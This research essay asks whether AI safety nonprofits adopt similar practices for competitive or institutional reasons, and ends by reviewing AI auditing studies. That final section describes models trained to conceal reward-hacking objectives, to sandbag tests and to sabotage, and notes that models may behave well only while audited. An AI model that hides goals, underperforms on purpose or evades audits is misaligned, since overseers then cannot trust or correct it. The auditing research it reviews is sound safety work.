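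The statistical evidence is also weak. The results for smaller rivals in the first test and larger rivals in the second are significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%. If the first test's three versions were independent, there would be a 27% chance that at least one reached the 10% level by luck. They overlap, so the real figure is probably lower, but it isn't negligible. Only the combined result for the arrival of any rival is significant at the 5% level.

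Although there was no evidence of imitation, a moderate amount could easily have gone undetected. The data are compatible with a company's odds of choosing an auditor being 21% higher if that auditor served one of its rivals.

An institutional theorist could also object that the design leaves out the most important similarity. The sample had 573 former clients before the final selection step, and 92% of them moved to one of the four big firms. The researchers excluded the other 46 because large and small auditors aren't close substitutes. Perhaps companies chose the big four because they audit better, or perhaps because a respectable company was expected to have one of them. Either way, nearly all the companies made the same choice, and the test covers only how they divided themselves among four rather similar firms.

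One of the control variables, the share of a company's industry that an auditor already had, is ambiguous too. Each additional 10 percentage points of share raised the auditor's odds of being chosen by about 12%. The researchers call this variable expertise, but choosing the auditor that most of your industry uses is also frequency imitation, as in Haunschild and Miner's study of investment banks. The control may therefore have absorbed some of the imitation that the researchers were looking for.

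A study of direct rivals may miss imitation, because a company might avoid copying its rivals and still copy admired companies in other industries. Barnett, Xiao and Zhou cite Mary Still and David Strang's finding that teams studying other companies' methods for a large financial firm tended not to choose its competitors. When Barnett, Xiao and Zhou checked whether clients followed the leaders of their own industry, they found no significant effect. They also reply, fairly, that institutional researchers had chosen this setting to demonstrate imitation and had often predicted that companies would copy their rivals.

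Even if we fully accept the result, we learn little from it about competitive isomorphism, because the study tests whether rivals keep apart, not whether they converge on whatever works best.

### Does conformity improve performance?

The results of individual studies like these depend heavily on their settings, so averages across many studies are useful. In a 2007 working paper, Heugens and Lander combined 234 correlations from 51 studies. Some are between institutional pressure and similarity among organizations, and others are between conformity and performance.

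The institutional pressures had small effects. The average correlation with similarity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.07 for coercive pressure, 0.09 for mimetic pressure and 0.10 for normative pressure. Squaring these correlations shows that each pressure accounts for about 1% or less of the variation in similarity.

Most of the studies tested institutional theory and may not have measured competition, so their weak results don't show that competition explains the other 99%. That 99% also includes the effects of measurement error, history, and the preferences of the people in charge.

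The findings on performance in the 2007 working paper and the article that followed it seem to conflict. According to the working paper's abstract, conformity tends to bring symbolic benefits, such as a better reputation, but not substantive ones, such as lower costs. *Structure! agency! (and other quarrels)* (Heugens and Lander, 2009) reports that conformity improves both symbolic and substantive performance.

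The numbers in the working paper make the change less surprising.

| Benefit of conformity | Number of correlations | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | 80% credibility interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 16 | 0.18 | 0.14 to 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.28 |
| Substantive | 34 | 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.38 | −0.15 to 0.63 |

The confidence interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average, while the credibility interval gives the range that contains the true relationship in 80% of settings. The average substantive benefit was already positive in 2007, and slightly larger than the symbolic one. But it varied much more between settings, and in some of them conformity seems to have been associated with worse performance.

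The working paper's abstract therefore overstated the result. It would have been more accurate to say that symbolic benefits appeared nearly everywhere, while substantive benefits appeared on average but not everywhere. That is compatible with the 2009 conclusion, and the two versions' readings of the evidence differ less than their abstracts suggest.

A substantive benefit needn't mean that the organization does better work. Heugens and Lander give higher stock market valuations as one example, but a company's valuation depends on what investors think of it. If investors like companies that have a certain committee, setting one up could raise a company's share price without improving its products. The equivalent for a nonprofit would be a larger grant, which is the kind of reward the institutional explanation predicts.

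It is also uncertain whether conformity leads to success or the other way around. Successful organizations can afford the personnel departments and evaluation staff that organizations are expected to have. Others may also treat whatever successful organizations do as the norm, in which case those organizations conform automatically.

Correlations between pressure and similarity were about 0.11 higher in studies that compared organizations at one date than in studies that followed them over time. That gap is larger than the average effect of any of the three pressures. Heugens and Lander suggest that organizations converge in bursts and drift apart again later. Another possibility is that single-date studies often pick up similarities that were there from the beginning.

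The correlations also tended to be larger in more recent studies. Heugens and Lander suspect that once the theory was established, studies that contradicted it became harder to publish. They checked for this bias by comparing published with unpublished work and found little difference (60% of published tests supported the theory, compared with 55% of unpublished ones). But only four of the 51 studies were unpublished, so the check couldn't have revealed much.

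### Which process did the studies measure?

Mizruchi and Fein (1999), in *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge*, examined 26 articles that had tried to measure DiMaggio and Powell's coercive, mimetic and normative pressures. They showed that a measure of one pressure could often measure another equally well.

For example, suppose a nonprofit publishes an evaluation policy a year after its three closest peers did. A researcher might record this as imitation, but the data would be identical if a shared funder had asked all four for a policy (coercive pressure) or if their directors had taken the same management course (normative pressure).

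Researchers have tended to call such patterns imitation. Mizruchi and Fein attributed this to American academics' reluctance to explain things by power and coercion. Heugens and Lander later found the same imbalance in the studies they collected, which had 89 correlations for mimetic pressure, 56 for coercive and 39 for normative.

The same problem affects comparisons with the competitive explanation. Barnett, Xiao and Zhou cite a study in which colleges were more likely to start recycling programs if socially similar colleges had done so, which its author took as a sign of imitation. But similar colleges have similar students, who may have demanded recycling on both campuses. They also have similar budgets, so a program that saved money at one would probably save money at the other. Researchers can therefore read a count of who adopted after whom as support for whichever explanation they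 started with.

### How much carries over to grant-funded research?

Christine Oliver's 1988 study, *The Collective Strategy Framework*, is the closest in subject to AI safety nonprofits. She tested competing predictions about isomorphism on voluntary social service organizations, which, like most AI safety nonprofits, get most of their money from people other than their beneficiaries. Besides the ecological and institutional predictions, she tested a third, from strategic choice theories, which hold that leaders have real freedom to decide what their organizations do.

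The third explanation, that founders simply share an interest, is important for a young field. If twenty founders all start interpretability groups because the subject fascinates them, nobody has pressured them and no rival has failed. A test that compared only competitive and institutional isomorphism would have to attribute the similarity to one or the other. The founders' interest may come from shared training, which would make it partly normative, but we'd need evidence of that.

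The pattern of early and late adopters probably applies better to fellowships than to research agendas, because it depends on early adopters being able to tell whether a practice solves their problem. This is much easier with a fellowship than with an agenda. Fellowships could therefore have spread for practical reasons at first and become expected later.

The liberal arts colleges show that a norm is weaker when an organization can get money from people who don't share it. A few AI safety organizations, such as Goodfire and Elicit, may be able to do this because they sell products or have raised venture capital. If the same pattern holds in AI safety, unusual behavior should be more common among these companies than among nonprofits that depend on one or two foundations. But investors have their own norms, so the companies might conform to those instead.

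The Andersen result applies least to AI safety nonprofits. Companies avoided sharing an auditor with their rivals because auditors know secrets that rivals could use. AI safety nonprofits publish much of what they learn, and some share services such as those of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, even though they presumably apply to the same funders. They might still avoid crowded research topics, but for a different reason, and the auditor study doesn't measure how strong that reason is.

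Dependence on funders is more promising. In the 2007 data, organizations that depended more on others for resources tended to have more similar policies, with an average correlation of 0.21, but dependence had practically no relationship with how similar their structures were. The relationship with policies varied so much between settings that it may have been absent or even reversed in some. But if it holds for AI safety nonprofits, funders' influence might be clearer in what the nonprofits choose to do than in how they arrange their departments.

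Legitimacy and competition may also work better as parts of one explanation than as rivals. In *Better Together*, Lander and Heugens (2017) combined the results of studies on how the number of organizations in a population affects openings and closures. They found that ecological models explained both better when they included institutional variables. For instance, public and political acceptance of a type of organization strengthened the effect of the number of organizations on openings, and reduced closures. A growing field like AI safety could therefore have both more competition for grants and more agreement about what a proper nonprofit looks like.

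Another obstacle to running these tests on research nonprofits is that research quality can be measured only roughly, whereas the hospital researchers could measure efficiency and the college researchers could count students. A study of AI safety nonprofits could measure legitimacy fairly well, by asking funders which organizations they respect. This difference in measurement would bias the result toward the institutional explanation.

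Error in a measure weakens its correlations. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability. Suppose adopting a practice has a true correlation of 0.3 with research quality and 0.2 with legitimacy. Suppose also that our measure of research quality has a reliability of 0.25, about the same as a single grant review in the Norwegian data, and our measure of legitimacy has a reliability of 0.81. We would then observe correlations of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for quality and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for legitimacy. Legitimacy would appear to matter more, even though quality has the stronger true correlation.

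## What evidence would favor each explanation?

The most useful evidence would come from practices whose reputation doesn't match their results. Suppose AI safety nonprofits learn that a respected practice doesn't help their work, but their funders still like it. Dropping the practice would favor the competitive explanation, while keeping it to satisfy funders would favor the institutional one. The spread of a practice that is both respected and useful would be much weaker evidence, because both explanations predict it.

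Clear cases like this are probably rare, so researchers will mostly have to rely on weaker evidence.

### Observations that separate the explanations

Each observation in the table favors one explanation, but the other could account for it with an extra assumption.

| Observation | Favors | How the other explanation could account for it |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofits that most need a practice adopt it first, but need doesn't predict who adopts it later | Competitive for early adopters, institutional for late ones | Early adopters faced the most pressure, or late adopters waited until the practice was cheaper |
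| Practices that funders can see converge more than practices they can't see | Institutional | Rivals can see these practices too, so they can copy the ones that work |
| Nonprofits adopt a practice on paper but work as before | Institutional | They hoped it would help but carried it out badly |
| Nonprofits drop a practice after bad results | Competitive | Funders saw the same results and stopped expecting it |
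| Nonprofits with very different funders converge too | Competitive | Their directors had the same training or copied the same admired organization |
| Nonprofits without the practice do worse on outcomes that funders don't control | Competitive | Well-run nonprofits do better work and can also afford to conform |

The order in which nonprofits adopt a practice is informative only if we measure their need for it separately. For a fellowship, we might count the research jobs a nonprofit has been unable to fill. But a nonprofit with many unfilled jobs may also be large and closely watched by funders, so it could have started its fellowship early in response to their pressure. For late adopters, we'd check old budgets to see whether fellowships had become cheaper to run, and ask directors what they knew about the careers of earlier fellows.

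If the share of nonprofits that publish a theory of change rose from 40% to 80%, while the share that have an outsider check their code stayed at 30%, the difference could reflect conformity, because funders read theories of change but rarely see code checks. It could also arise because directors find it easier to copy what they can read on a rival's website. A better test would use practices that other nonprofits can see but funders can't, such as methods of running experiments, which researchers know from their old teams when they change jobs. If these methods converge as quickly as the contents of grant proposals, funders' attention probably isn't the reason.

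Decoupling can occur when a director only wanted approval for having an evaluation policy, or when a director sincerely wanted better evaluations but had nobody with time to do them. The two cases should look different once someone points out the problem. A director who wanted better evaluations has a reason to fix or scrap the policy, while one who only wanted approval can leave it alone.

Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Choi (2011), in *Distinguishing among Mechanisms of Social Contagion in New Product Adoption*, make a related distinction when they separate learning about a product's benefits and risks from following norms of proper behavior. A director who started a fellowship because she had learned of its benefits should reconsider it if her fellows keep leaving the field. If she closes it while funders are still offering money for fellowships, the institutional explanation does little to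 account for her decision. Keeping it open after one bad year is much weaker evidence, because the year may have been unlucky and closing a program means laying off its staff.

If nonprofits with different funders, such as a foundation, a government and paying customers, all adopt the same practice, pressure from one funder can't be the whole reason. Mimetic or normative pressure could still explain it, since neither requires a shared funder. Evidence that these nonprofits were growing less alike wouldn't refute the institutional explanation either. *The Typical Tools for the Job* (Schneiberg and Clemens 2006), a review of research methods in institutional theory, cites a study of inpatient psychiatric care in which institutional pressure sometimes increased the differences among public, for-profit and nonprofit hospitals.

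Outcomes that funders don't control might include whether other researchers can reproduce a nonprofit's findings or whether engineers keep using its software. They don't include whether the nonprofit survives. According to Schneiberg and Clemens, voluntary social service agencies were less likely to close if they had registered as charities and appeared in a community directory. Perhaps these credentials made the agencies more legitimate, or well-run agencies were more likely to have them. The same uncertainty about cause affects any comparison between nonprofits that have a practice and those that don't. Comparing each nonprofit's work before and after it adopted the practice would help, though a new director might have changed several things at once.

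### Mistaking a shared cause for copying

Some researchers measure copying in a way that can't rule out a shared cause. For example, *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism* criticizes a study that counted it as imitation whenever two peer companies chose the same auditor.

A well-known study of doctors may contain a similar mistake. In the 1950s, sociologists followed 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities as they began to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline. Their book, *Medical Innovation*, seemed to show that doctors influenced each other. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) added data on drug advertising, and the apparent influence disappeared.

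The company that launched the drug budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year and also sent salesmen. When doctors described what had first influenced them, 57% credited salesmen and 7% colleagues, although 20% said colleagues had influenced them most. Doctors who got the same letters and visits could have adopted the drug at about the same time without ever speaking to each other. This reanalysis is also open to dispute, because in a later model that allowed for conditions shared by doctors in the same city at the same time, social ties did matter.

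A funder that announces a grant program for fellowships is in much the same position as the drug company. To separate the funder's influence from copying, we'd need to know which nonprofits were eligible for the money and when they heard about it.

A graph of adoptions over time won't show which explanation is right either. Van den Bulte and Lilien point out that adoption can start slowly, speed up and level off, like the spread of an infection, even if buyers don't influence each other. This happens when a product's price falls steadily and buyers' price limits cluster around an average.

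### Mistaking like-minded founders for influence

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, ask why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, or they may be friends because they both love thrills, in which case Ian might have jumped anyway. Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to form ties homophily.

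Suppose Ana starts an interpretability group and her friend Ben starts one a year later. People tend to befriend others like themselves, so Ana and Ben are likely to share tastes that affect what they choose to work on. Ana's choice therefore helps predict Ben's even if he paid no attention to it. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unrecorded trait affects both whom people befriend and what they choose, data on friendships and choices can't separate the trait's effect from influence without strong further assumptions.

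Even if we found that small nonprofits followed the prominent ones they admire, and not the other way around, this alone wouldn't prove influence. Some researchers had hoped to detect influence from one-sided friendships. If Ben names Ana as a friend but she doesn't name him, influence should run mainly from her to him. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network of 400 people who never influenced each other 5,000 times. The estimated effect in one direction should have been larger than the effect in the other in about half the runs, but it was larger in about 77% of them.

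Copying among friends can also make it look as if a shared trait led them to the same choice. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave each person a fixed trait, made people with the same trait more likely to be friends, and set everyone's first choice by a coin toss. People then repeatedly copied a randomly picked friend. The trait came to predict the choice, although it had no effect on it. If most of the directors with physics degrees run interpretability groups, their background in physics may have drawn them to the subject, or they may have copied friends who were also physicists.

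Researchers can measure influence if they can observe the traits that shaped either the friendships or the choices. For founders, this might mean reading what they wrote about AI safety before they met. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) warns that it is generally impossible to account for all homophily unless researchers control how the data are collected and can gather a great deal of detail. There are few enough AI safety founders that a thorough researcher could collect a lot about each one, but some relevant traits would still be hard to record.

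### The reflection problem

Even with good data on each organization's needs, a group's average behavior may not show whether its members influence each other. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) compares this to watching a person and their mirror image move together. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell which was moving the other, or whether something else was moving both, however long they watched.

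The share of nonprofits in each city that run fellowships may not show whether they copy one another. Suppose 60% of the nonprofits in one city run fellowships and 30% of those in another do. The nonprofits' own needs could produce those rates without any copying. Needs and copying together could also produce them, if needs alone would lead to rates of 30% and 15% and each nonprofit's chance of running a fellowship rose by half a percentage point for every percentage point of its city's nonprofits that run one. The rates would then be 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 60% and 15% + 0.5 × 30% = 30%.

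In general, if y is the share of a group that has the practice, n is the share that would have it without any influence, and b is the strength of influence (below 1), then y = n + by, so

y = n / (1 − b).

A survey that measures only y can't tell us n and b separately.

Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, works out what data would help separate the effect of nonprofits' needs from their influence on each other. Needs must vary among the nonprofits in each city, or we can't separate the effect of those needs from the effect of being in that city. Average needs must also vary between cities, or influence gives us no difference between cities to study. Comparing nonprofits within a city then shows how much need matters by itself. If the gap between cities is larger than their needs can explain, influence may account for the rest, provided that nothing else about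 the cities differs.

We also have to know which organizations a director pays attention to. Manski shows that researchers who don't know this in advance can't learn it from behavior alone. A director in London may pay much more attention to a lab in Berkeley than to the charity next door, in which case city averages are the wrong thing to compare.

Manski thinks this explains why the dispute has lasted so long. Many economists treat apparent social influence as an illusion, while sociologists tend to regard it as fundamental. Both groups can keep their views because the available data on behavior fit either view.

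### Treating a missing technical reason as proof of a cultural one

Institutional researchers have often argued by elimination. They show that organizations or countries are becoming alike and that practical needs don't predict who adopts what, then conclude that culture must be responsible. Schneiberg and Clemens trace this argument to studies of national education systems. School enrollment and policies were surprisingly uniform across countries and had little or no connection to what each country's economy seemed to need, so the researchers credited a shared world culture.

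Schneiberg and Clemens accept that such studies show that an organization's surroundings matter. But they don't think the studies prove that culture is the reason, because those surroundings also include laws and powerful organizations. If AI safety nonprofits adopted a practice they didn't need, a funder might have demanded it, or several founders might simply have liked the idea.

The conclusion that no practical reason exists may be wrong. If we measured staff shortages badly, they could fail to predict fellowships even if they caused most of them. Need also can't predict adoption when every nonprofit needs the practice equally. Accounting software is useful to nearly every nonprofit, so a nonprofit's characteristics may be of little help in predicting when it buys some, even though it does so for practical reasons.

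Schneiberg and Clemens recommend looking for direct evidence of norms, especially when someone breaks one. If a respected nonprofit closed its fellowship, for example, critics might object that it would now struggle to find researchers, or that serious organizations train newcomers. The second objection would be better evidence of a norm, though critics who care about propriety may still prefer to talk about results.

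### Dated adoption histories

Researchers could pick a few practices and find out when each nonprofit adopted them, who proposed them, what that person knew about them and whether the nonprofit later dropped them. Archived web pages, old grant applications, board minutes and interviews could supply much of this. The sample has to include both nonprofits that closed and those that never adopted the practices.

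Dates can rule out some causes. A preference that a funder first formed in 2022 can't explain a fellowship that began in 2019. Dates also let researchers compare changes after the funder announces its preference. Suppose the number of fellowships then rises from 6 to 14 among 20 nonprofits that depend on the funder, and from 6 to 8 among 20 that don't. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the announcement accounts for six of the eight new fellowships among the dependent nonprofits.

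That assumption could easily be false. The funder may have chosen those nonprofits because their directors already liked fellowships, or made the announcement after hearing that they planned to start some. A sudden outside event gives a better comparison, as the collapse of Arthur Andersen did for auditors. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending a charitable fund that had supported AI safety work. Researchers could check whether nonprofits that lost this money became more like the grantees of the remaining funders. But those nonprofits may have dropped unusual projects just because they could no longer afford them.

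Some adoption dates will be missing. Manski advises starting with what the data show without any assumptions. If 12 of 40 nonprofits adopted a practice before the announcement, 18 adopted it afterwards and the dates for 10 are unknown, the share of early adopters is between 30% and 55%. A researcher who leaves out the 10 would report 40%, which is correct only if the missing cases resemble the others.

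Private documents can provide evidence that the dates can't. Schneiberg and Clemens suggest comparing what people say in public with what they say when powerful people can't hear them. If an organization conforms because it is forced to, they expect its members to agree in public but complain in private and look for ways around the rules. If people believe in the norm, they should defend it in private too. If they take the practice for granted, they may never discuss it and may find the alternatives baffling. If competition explains the practice, we would expect private discussion of what it costs and whether it works.

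Good histories of these nonprofits could show whether funders wanted a practice before or after the nonprofits adopted it, and what reasons directors gave at the time, but not whether the practice improved the research. Interviews are weaker evidence than documents from the time, because directors may remember a decision as more sensible than it was.

### An experiment with grantmakers

Researchers could write short grant proposals, randomly add conventional features such as a fellowship or a well-known adviser, and ask grantmakers to rate the proposals. Because fellowships are assigned at random, any consistent difference in ratings between proposals with and without one would show how much a fellowship affects grantmakers' opinions.

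A preference for fellowships would fit both explanations, because grantmakers may believe that nonprofits with fellowships do better research. Researchers could test for this belief by also varying the evidence about results. Suppose proposals are rated 4.0 on average without a fellowship and 4.8 with one. Some of the proposals with fellowships also describe a convincing trial in which the applicant's earlier fellowship did not improve its research or hiring. If the average rating for these proposals falls to about 4.0, grantmakers had been treating the fellowship as a sign of good work. If it stays near 4.8, they value fellowships for some other reason, which is closer to what the institutional explanation predicts.

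The experiment can't show that fellowships help, that nonprofits start them to please funders, or how grantmakers behave with real money. Grantmakers often know real applicants or can call someone who does, but an invented applicant has no reputation. Sending fake applications without warning would be somewhat more realistic, but it would waste the time of people who already struggle to review the real ones. So grantmakers would have to agree to take part, and some might hide a preference they found embarrassing.

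### Applicants on either side of a funding line

At a fund with a scoring threshold of 2.9, like the one the Long-Term Future Fund has used, an applicant who scores 3.0 is probably much like one who scores 2.8, but only the higher scorer gets the money. Comparing many such applicants a few years later shows what the grant changed. The low reliability of grant reviews helps this comparison, because who lands just above the threshold depends largely on luck.

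If the funded applicants become more like the fund's other grantees than the rejected ones do, the grant probably caused it. If both groups adopt the same practices at the same rate, dependence on that fund isn't the reason. The comparison could also show how often rejection causes a nonprofit to close. If rejected nonprofits can easily find money elsewhere, competition for grants is a weak force.

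Comparing funded and rejected applicants can't show why a grant makes nonprofits more alike. A grantee may start a fellowship because the fund asked for one, or because the grantee had always wanted one and can now pay for it. The comparison also misses anything that happened before the application. If every applicant copied last year's winners when writing its proposal, the pressure to conform would have affected both groups equally, and the comparison would show no difference.

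In practice, the fund would also have to share its scores, including those of rejected applicants, and researchers would have to trace people whose projects may never have started. Fund managers must also not have adjusted scores to lift their favorites above the funding threshold. If managers discuss borderline cases and can add a score late, researchers would need to check for this, for instance by looking for a suspicious number of applications just above the threshold.

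### Is the field large enough?

Suppose we want to know whether nonprofits with a practice fail less often, and the true failure rates are 10% with it and 30% without it. By the usual standards, a study should have at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) and a 5% risk of reporting one when there is none. For failure rates p and q, the number of organizations needed in each group is roughly

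(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.04, or about 59 organizations per group and 118 in total. A common variant gives 62 per group.

The 2025 count of 116 active organizations wasn't limited to nonprofits, so a study of nonprofits alone would fall well short of the 118 needed. The calculation also assumes that exactly half of the organizations use the practice, which is unlikely if people describe it as standard. If 80% used it, the study would need about 230 organizations, because the comparison depends heavily on the small group without it.

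Even if we studied every organization in the field and knew exactly how many had failed, we would still have to ask whether the practice affected survival or a few organizations were unlucky.

Failure rates of 10% and 30% are also optimistic. At the closure rate of about 1.5% a year estimated from the 2025 list, about 7% of the organizations would close within five years, and it would take about 15 years for 20% to close. A comparison between 5% and 10% is therefore more realistic over five years.

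| Failure rates with and without the practice | Organizations needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | about 17 |
| 10% and 30% | about 59 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |

A smaller study, with 33 organizations per group, would miss a difference between 10% and 30% almost half the time. Smaller differences would reach statistical significance only when chance had exaggerated them. If the true rates were 10% and 20%, for example, the observed gap would have to be roughly 17 percentage points to be significant, nearly twice the real one. Anyone who read only the significant results would therefore greatly overestimate the practice's importance.

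More common outcomes are easier to study than closures, but not always by much. Suppose a grant raises the share of applicants that start a fellowship from 25% to 50%. Detecting this by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line would take about 55 on each side. A small fund might need years to get that many, and some of its applicants would be individuals who could never run a fellowship.

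The grantmaker experiment does better because each person rates many proposals. If 30 grantmakers rated 12 proposals each, researchers would have 360 ratings. If half of the proposals include a fellowship, grantmakers have similar preferences, and ratings on a seven-point scale otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1.5, the experiment could detect a preference of about 0.44 points. But there are perhaps 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent AI safety grantmakers in the world, so a large share of the profession would have to take part.

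Adoption histories can be informative with fewer cases, because a single document can settle why one nonprofit adopted a practice. If a director wrote to her board that she doubted a fellowship would help but that the nonprofit's main funder wanted one, we would know a good deal about why the nonprofit started it. We would probably learn more about why nonprofits adopt fellowships from twenty cases this well documented than from a survival analysis of the whole field.

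## Is there evidence that the shared practices work?

There is evidence for some research methods, because researchers can plant a known problem in an AI model and check whether a method finds it. Several auditing techniques have passed such tests, though mostly on the easier cases. Sparse autoencoders, a tool that many interpretability researchers adopted, mostly performed worse than simpler alternatives. There is much less evidence on organizational practices. Fellowships publish where their alumni work, but not what happened to similar people they turned away. Companies and governments use capability evaluations, but it is hard to tell whether the evaluations improve their decisions.

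Testing a research method doesn't show whether the organization using it is effective. A nonprofit could have the best available method for finding hidden problems and still study models that don't matter, or report its findings to people who ignore them.

The competitive explanation also requires the shared practice to work better than the alternatives. If short courses train researchers as well as fellowships do, a nonprofit that runs courses is under no competitive pressure to switch to fellowships.

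### Auditing models with planted problems

In an auditing game, one team builds a flaw into a model and other teams try to identify it. Marks and colleagues proposed these games as a check on AI audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue and conceal an objective that involved reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger test. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

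People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer, and skilled auditors are hard to recruit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents. A single agent found the model's objective 13% of the time and tended to get stuck on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. But Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game, which involved only one model.

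Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behavior appears in four models, which differ in how they learned it and how they learned not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten was right.

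| What the agent could use | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and having the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, and having the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, and choosing how the model's answers begin, across many prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat, and transcripts from a general automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, and altering the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

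The three best tools each use a second AI model to write a wide range of prompts, then give all the answers to the agent. None of them reads or changes the internals of the model being tested. Tools that do so performed worse, and some performed worse than chat alone. For example, models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted its time on false leads.

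This makes interpretability tools look less useful than they did in Anthropic's 2025 game. Anthropic researchers worked on both projects, so a dispute between rival groups probably doesn't explain the difference. It may come from testing 56 models instead of one, or from using a different agent.

The best tools had a large advantage only on some models. The text-continuation tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had been penalized for confessing during training, and no tool beat ordinary chat on them by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind future AI models will resemble.

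Every model in AuditBench had a planted behavior, so the agent lost nothing by raising false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter game at the UK AI Security Institute with the nonprofit FAR.AI. Some of their models deliberately underperformed on tests, while others were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The investigators got most of the models wrong, partly because the harmless oddities looked suspicious.

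Anthropic has also tested its own auditing procedure, which comes closer to testing an organization. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, the company ran a lightweight version of its pre-release audit on five models, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work. The researcher who usually does this part of the audit had two hours and classified all five correctly. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time.

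The automated part of the audit alone would have caught only one saboteur. Its summaries of about 2,100 transcripts left out clear evidence against the other two, which the researcher found by reading the most suspicious transcripts. The saboteurs also didn't try to hide what they were doing. A model that recognizes an audit might behave well until it is over, and most automated audits are still easy to tell from real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real instructions and code to work with, and its realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

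There is good evidence that auditing works on planted problems that a model doesn't hide well. Some techniques also work better than others, but the evidence for this comes from models that are easier to audit. Treutlein and colleagues didn't compare Anthropic's procedure with anyone else's, so their result supports the claim that it works but not that it works better than other procedures.

### Sparse autoencoders and simpler tools

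A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature matches a concept a person would recognize, such as violence or French grammar. Nobody has a list of the concepts a real model uses, so researchers can't check the dictionary directly.

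Researchers can check whether a method helps with a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect when users were asking a model for something harmful, even if they disguised the request with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals). They trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources and with different jailbreaks. They expected sparse autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

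The competing method was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers and learns the weights from labeled examples. It scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. Detectors built on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. Detectors with about 20 features fit them but did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

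The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. All the questions in the data were harmless, so a detector could have scored well just by looking for question marks. Smith and colleagues fixed the data before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

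Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried the same kind of detection on many more datasets. The autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but they found that adding autoencoders to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also find flaws in the data. The two studies aren't independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But a separate group, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

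*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a companion post to the Kantamneni study, reports that the researchers repeatedly got a promising result for sparse autoencoders, looked hard for a strong alternative, and saw the advantage disappear. A nonprofit that tried only the autoencoder would have correctly concluded that it worked, but might not have known that a method needing fewer resources worked as well.

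The main defense of sparse autoencoders is that these studies tested them on the wrong task. *Position* (2025), a paper on using them to discover unknown concepts, argues that the negative results all come from looking for a concept the researcher already had in mind. Unlike a linear probe, an autoencoder doesn't need labeled examples of a concept, so it might find one that nobody thought to label.

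AuditBench is a fair test of this defense because the agent doesn't know what behavior it is looking for. In one group of models that were skeptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, which supports the claim about discovery. But with three other tools, the agent succeeded 14 or 15 times out of 16 on the same models, and overall the autoencoders helped very little. This may be partly due to how the agent used them. With a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions.

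The evidence suggests that the tool is no better than the alternatives at detecting a known concept. There is evidence that it works for exploring data or an unfamiliar model. Other tools have usually done as well or better there too, but researchers have run fewer comparisons.

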